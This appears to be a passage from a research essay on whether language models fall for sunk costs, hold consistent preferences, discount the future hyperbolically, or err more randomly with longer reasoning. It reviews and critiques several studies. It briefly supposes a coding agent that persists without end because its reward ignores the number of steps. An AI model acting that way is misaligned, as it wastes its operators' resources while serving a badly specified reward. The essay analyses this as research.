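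In a second study, the model advised a vice-president on the new investment. When a division had done badly, the model never endorsed reinvesting in it, but endorsed moving the money to the other division only 12.6% of the time. After a success, it endorsed moving the money away 85.8% of the time and reinvesting only 5.6% of the time. Barkett and colleagues describe the model's behavior in these studies as strong cost-benefit reasoning. However, the model usually endorsed leaving a recovering division and rarely endorsed leaving a failing one, which is hard to defend on those grounds.

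Next, two copies of the model discussed the decision for three rounds after a bad result. When the copies were equals, they escalated in 249 of 251 trials, compared with 115 of 249 when one was in charge and the other only advised. The difference would matter if it held up, but the figures conflict. The average share of money going to the consumer division is reported as 46.2% for one group, 99.2% for the other and 48.7% overall, which is impossible with two groups of nearly equal size.

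The fourth study produced the largest apparent effect for a single model. The model played an executive who had championed a declining division for over twenty years, and it gave that division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget. But the character owned stock options tied to the division, faced losing their job, and had a child's college fees to pay, so investing in the division could serve the character's future interests even if it was bad for the company. The study had no comparison group without these pressures, and the prompt raised the subject of sunk costs.

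An experiment by Malberg and colleagues (2024), cited in *CogBias* (2026), sounds closer to the test we need. Language models recommended continuing failing projects when the description mentioned sunk costs, even though stopping had the higher expected value. The same-future, different-past test would also vary the amount already spent.

That test should be easier to run on a language model than on a rat. An experimenter can start many copies of the same model with records that differ only in whether the agent has already taken 5 steps or 15, and tell each copy that 10 steps remain. No copy can quit before the comparison, which rules out attrition bias. The instructions would have to make clear that the number of steps already taken carries no information about the prize.

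### Whether larger models choose more consistently

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a utility function could describe the choices of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, swapping the order of the options to reduce its influence. They then fitted a statistical model in which the utility of each outcome varies at random around an average, and the outcome with the higher utility is preferred.

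Larger models fitted this description better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle. These models also valued gambles closer to the average value of their possible outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

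However, one departure from coherence, hyperbolic discounting, seemed to grow with scale. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various sums later. A hyperbolic curve, which drops steeply at first and then flattens, fitted the larger models' choices better, and an exponential curve, which drops by the same proportion each month, fitted them worse.

An agent that discounts hyperbolically may abandon its plans. Suppose it divides the value of a reward by 1 plus the number of months it must wait. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in a month, because the $1,500 is worth only $750 to it. If both payments are a year further off, they are worth about $77 and $107, so it plans to wait for the larger one. When the year has passed, it will change its mind and take the $1,000. Eswaran and Neary's farmer had the same kind of conflict between his plans and his later choices.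 Mazeika and colleagues measured how steeply the models discounted the future but didn't test whether the models would reverse a plan.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, challenge the idea that a single noisy ranking explains a language model's choices. They asked seven smaller open-weight models which of two jokes was funnier, whom a runaway car should kill, which city had more people, and which isotope had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the researchers varied the wording, order and labels.

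The test relies on a property of rankings in which every item has the same amount of noise. If a model prefers A to B in 92% of trials and B to C in 58%, it should prefer A to C in at least 92%. The models violated this requirement more often than sampling noise could explain in nearly every combination of model and task. The violations remained with the wording and order held fixed.

This doesn't directly contradict Mazeika and colleagues, whose fitted model allows some outcomes to have noisier utilities than others. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 5. A is then preferred to B 92% of the time, B to C 58%, and A to C only 65%. These preferences fail Chawla and colleagues' test even though they follow a single ranking with no cycle.

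Unequal noise can't explain everything Chawla and colleagues found. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. They suggest that such a model has several rankings, each consistent, and uses one of them at random for each choice. In the same way, a group of worms could choose in a circle even if no single worm did. On the car dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B behaved as if it had about 3.9 rankings and Gemma 4 31B as if it had one. The comparable figure for the human answers, which came from many people, was 2.6. Several models also seemed to have more than one ranking for city populations, which have right answers, so part of the inconsistency may reflect factual mistakes.

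Models are inconsistent about prices too. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate how much a person would pay for various items. If the person would pay $300 for a bicycle and $200 for a scooter, a $100 payment should make up for trading the bicycle for the scooter. The models' answers departed from this rule enough that no single utility function could accurately summarize them. Because the models were judging on someone else's behalf, this is less direct evidence about their own preferences.

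Even a consistent ranking may have little influence on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated Mazeika and colleagues' procedure with seven newer models. The fitted rankings predicted 94% of the choices held back for checking. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work was the best. In one version, the sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked high, and in the other, an outcome it had ranked low.

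Language models acting as blind judges preferred the work done for the favored outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear benefit. A direct appeal for effort produced the better piece 76.8% of the time, so the models could have worked harder. When the sponsor's cause was harmful, the work was worse than when there was no cause. A model trained to write well regardless of the sponsor's cause might show this pattern, so the result doesn't prove that the rankings are meaningless.

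Animals differ in this respect, because a starling that prefers one food will also fly further to get it. Neither this experiment nor the preference surveys tested whether a model would spend more on something after it had already spent a lot. An agent could rank 500 outcomes with perfect consistency and still keep spending on a bad option because of what it had already spent.

### Whether errors become more random

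In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of consistency. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and divided their errors into bias, which is the same every time, and variance, which changes between attempts. They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". For example, if an archer's arrows land 3 centimeters left of the center on average, with a variance of 16, the average squared error is 3² + 16 = 25, and the error-incoherence is 16/25, or 64%.

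The share of error due to variance rose with the length of reasoning in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models. Errors also varied more among answers that took longer than usual on the same question, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the rise. Larger Qwen3 models had a lower share on easy questions and tended to have a higher one on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as expected.

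*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the share of error due to variance isn't what people usually mean by incoherence. An archer with a bias of 1 and a variance of 4 has an average squared error of only 5, but variance accounts for 80% of it. This measure therefore rates the archer as more incoherent than a worse archer with a smaller share of error from variance. The critic also argues that consistency stayed the same or improved with model size in most of the experiments. A reply from the "Hot Mess" paper's side agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment.

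The measure would also miss a sunk-cost effect. The fox that always digs on through the frozen layer makes the same mistake every time, so its errors are all bias and its error-incoherence is zero. The coding agent that never gives up because its reward ignores the number of steps would also look consistent. The animals in Ott and colleagues' simulation, which ignore sunk costs but change their minds at random, would score high on error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues warn that bias from a badly specified reward could come to dominate as models improve.

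The paper grew out of a small survey that Sohl-Dickstein ran in 2023. Four researchers listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals, well-known people and organizations. Five researchers ranked them by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed utility function could explain their behavior. Within each group (living creatures, organizations and AI models), the entities ranked as more intelligent were also ranked as less coherent.

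The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein also allows that people may understand less of what clever animals do, which could make a crow seem less coherent than a sea anemone even if it isn't. His survey, which he calls a pilot, is evidence about how 11 researchers see these entities. A reader commenting on *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment* adds that AI comes about so differently from animals that a pattern among animals need not extend to it. This reader uses the difference between evolution and training to question a reassuring conclusion, whereas Byrnes and Pope use it to question an alarming one.

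The survey's raters considered AI models far less coherent than living creatures they judged equally intelligent. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that evolution may be responsible, because greater intelligence persists only in animals that use it to increase their fitness. But he adds that evolution doesn't necessarily select for coherence.

He also proposes a more objective measure for living things, the share of a limiting resource, such as food or time, that an animal spends on activities with no direct link to survival or reproduction. For a coding agent, the equivalent could be the share of its steps spent continuing an approach when a fresh start would have been better. Unlike the share of error due to variance, this would count persisting too long even if the agent did it every time.
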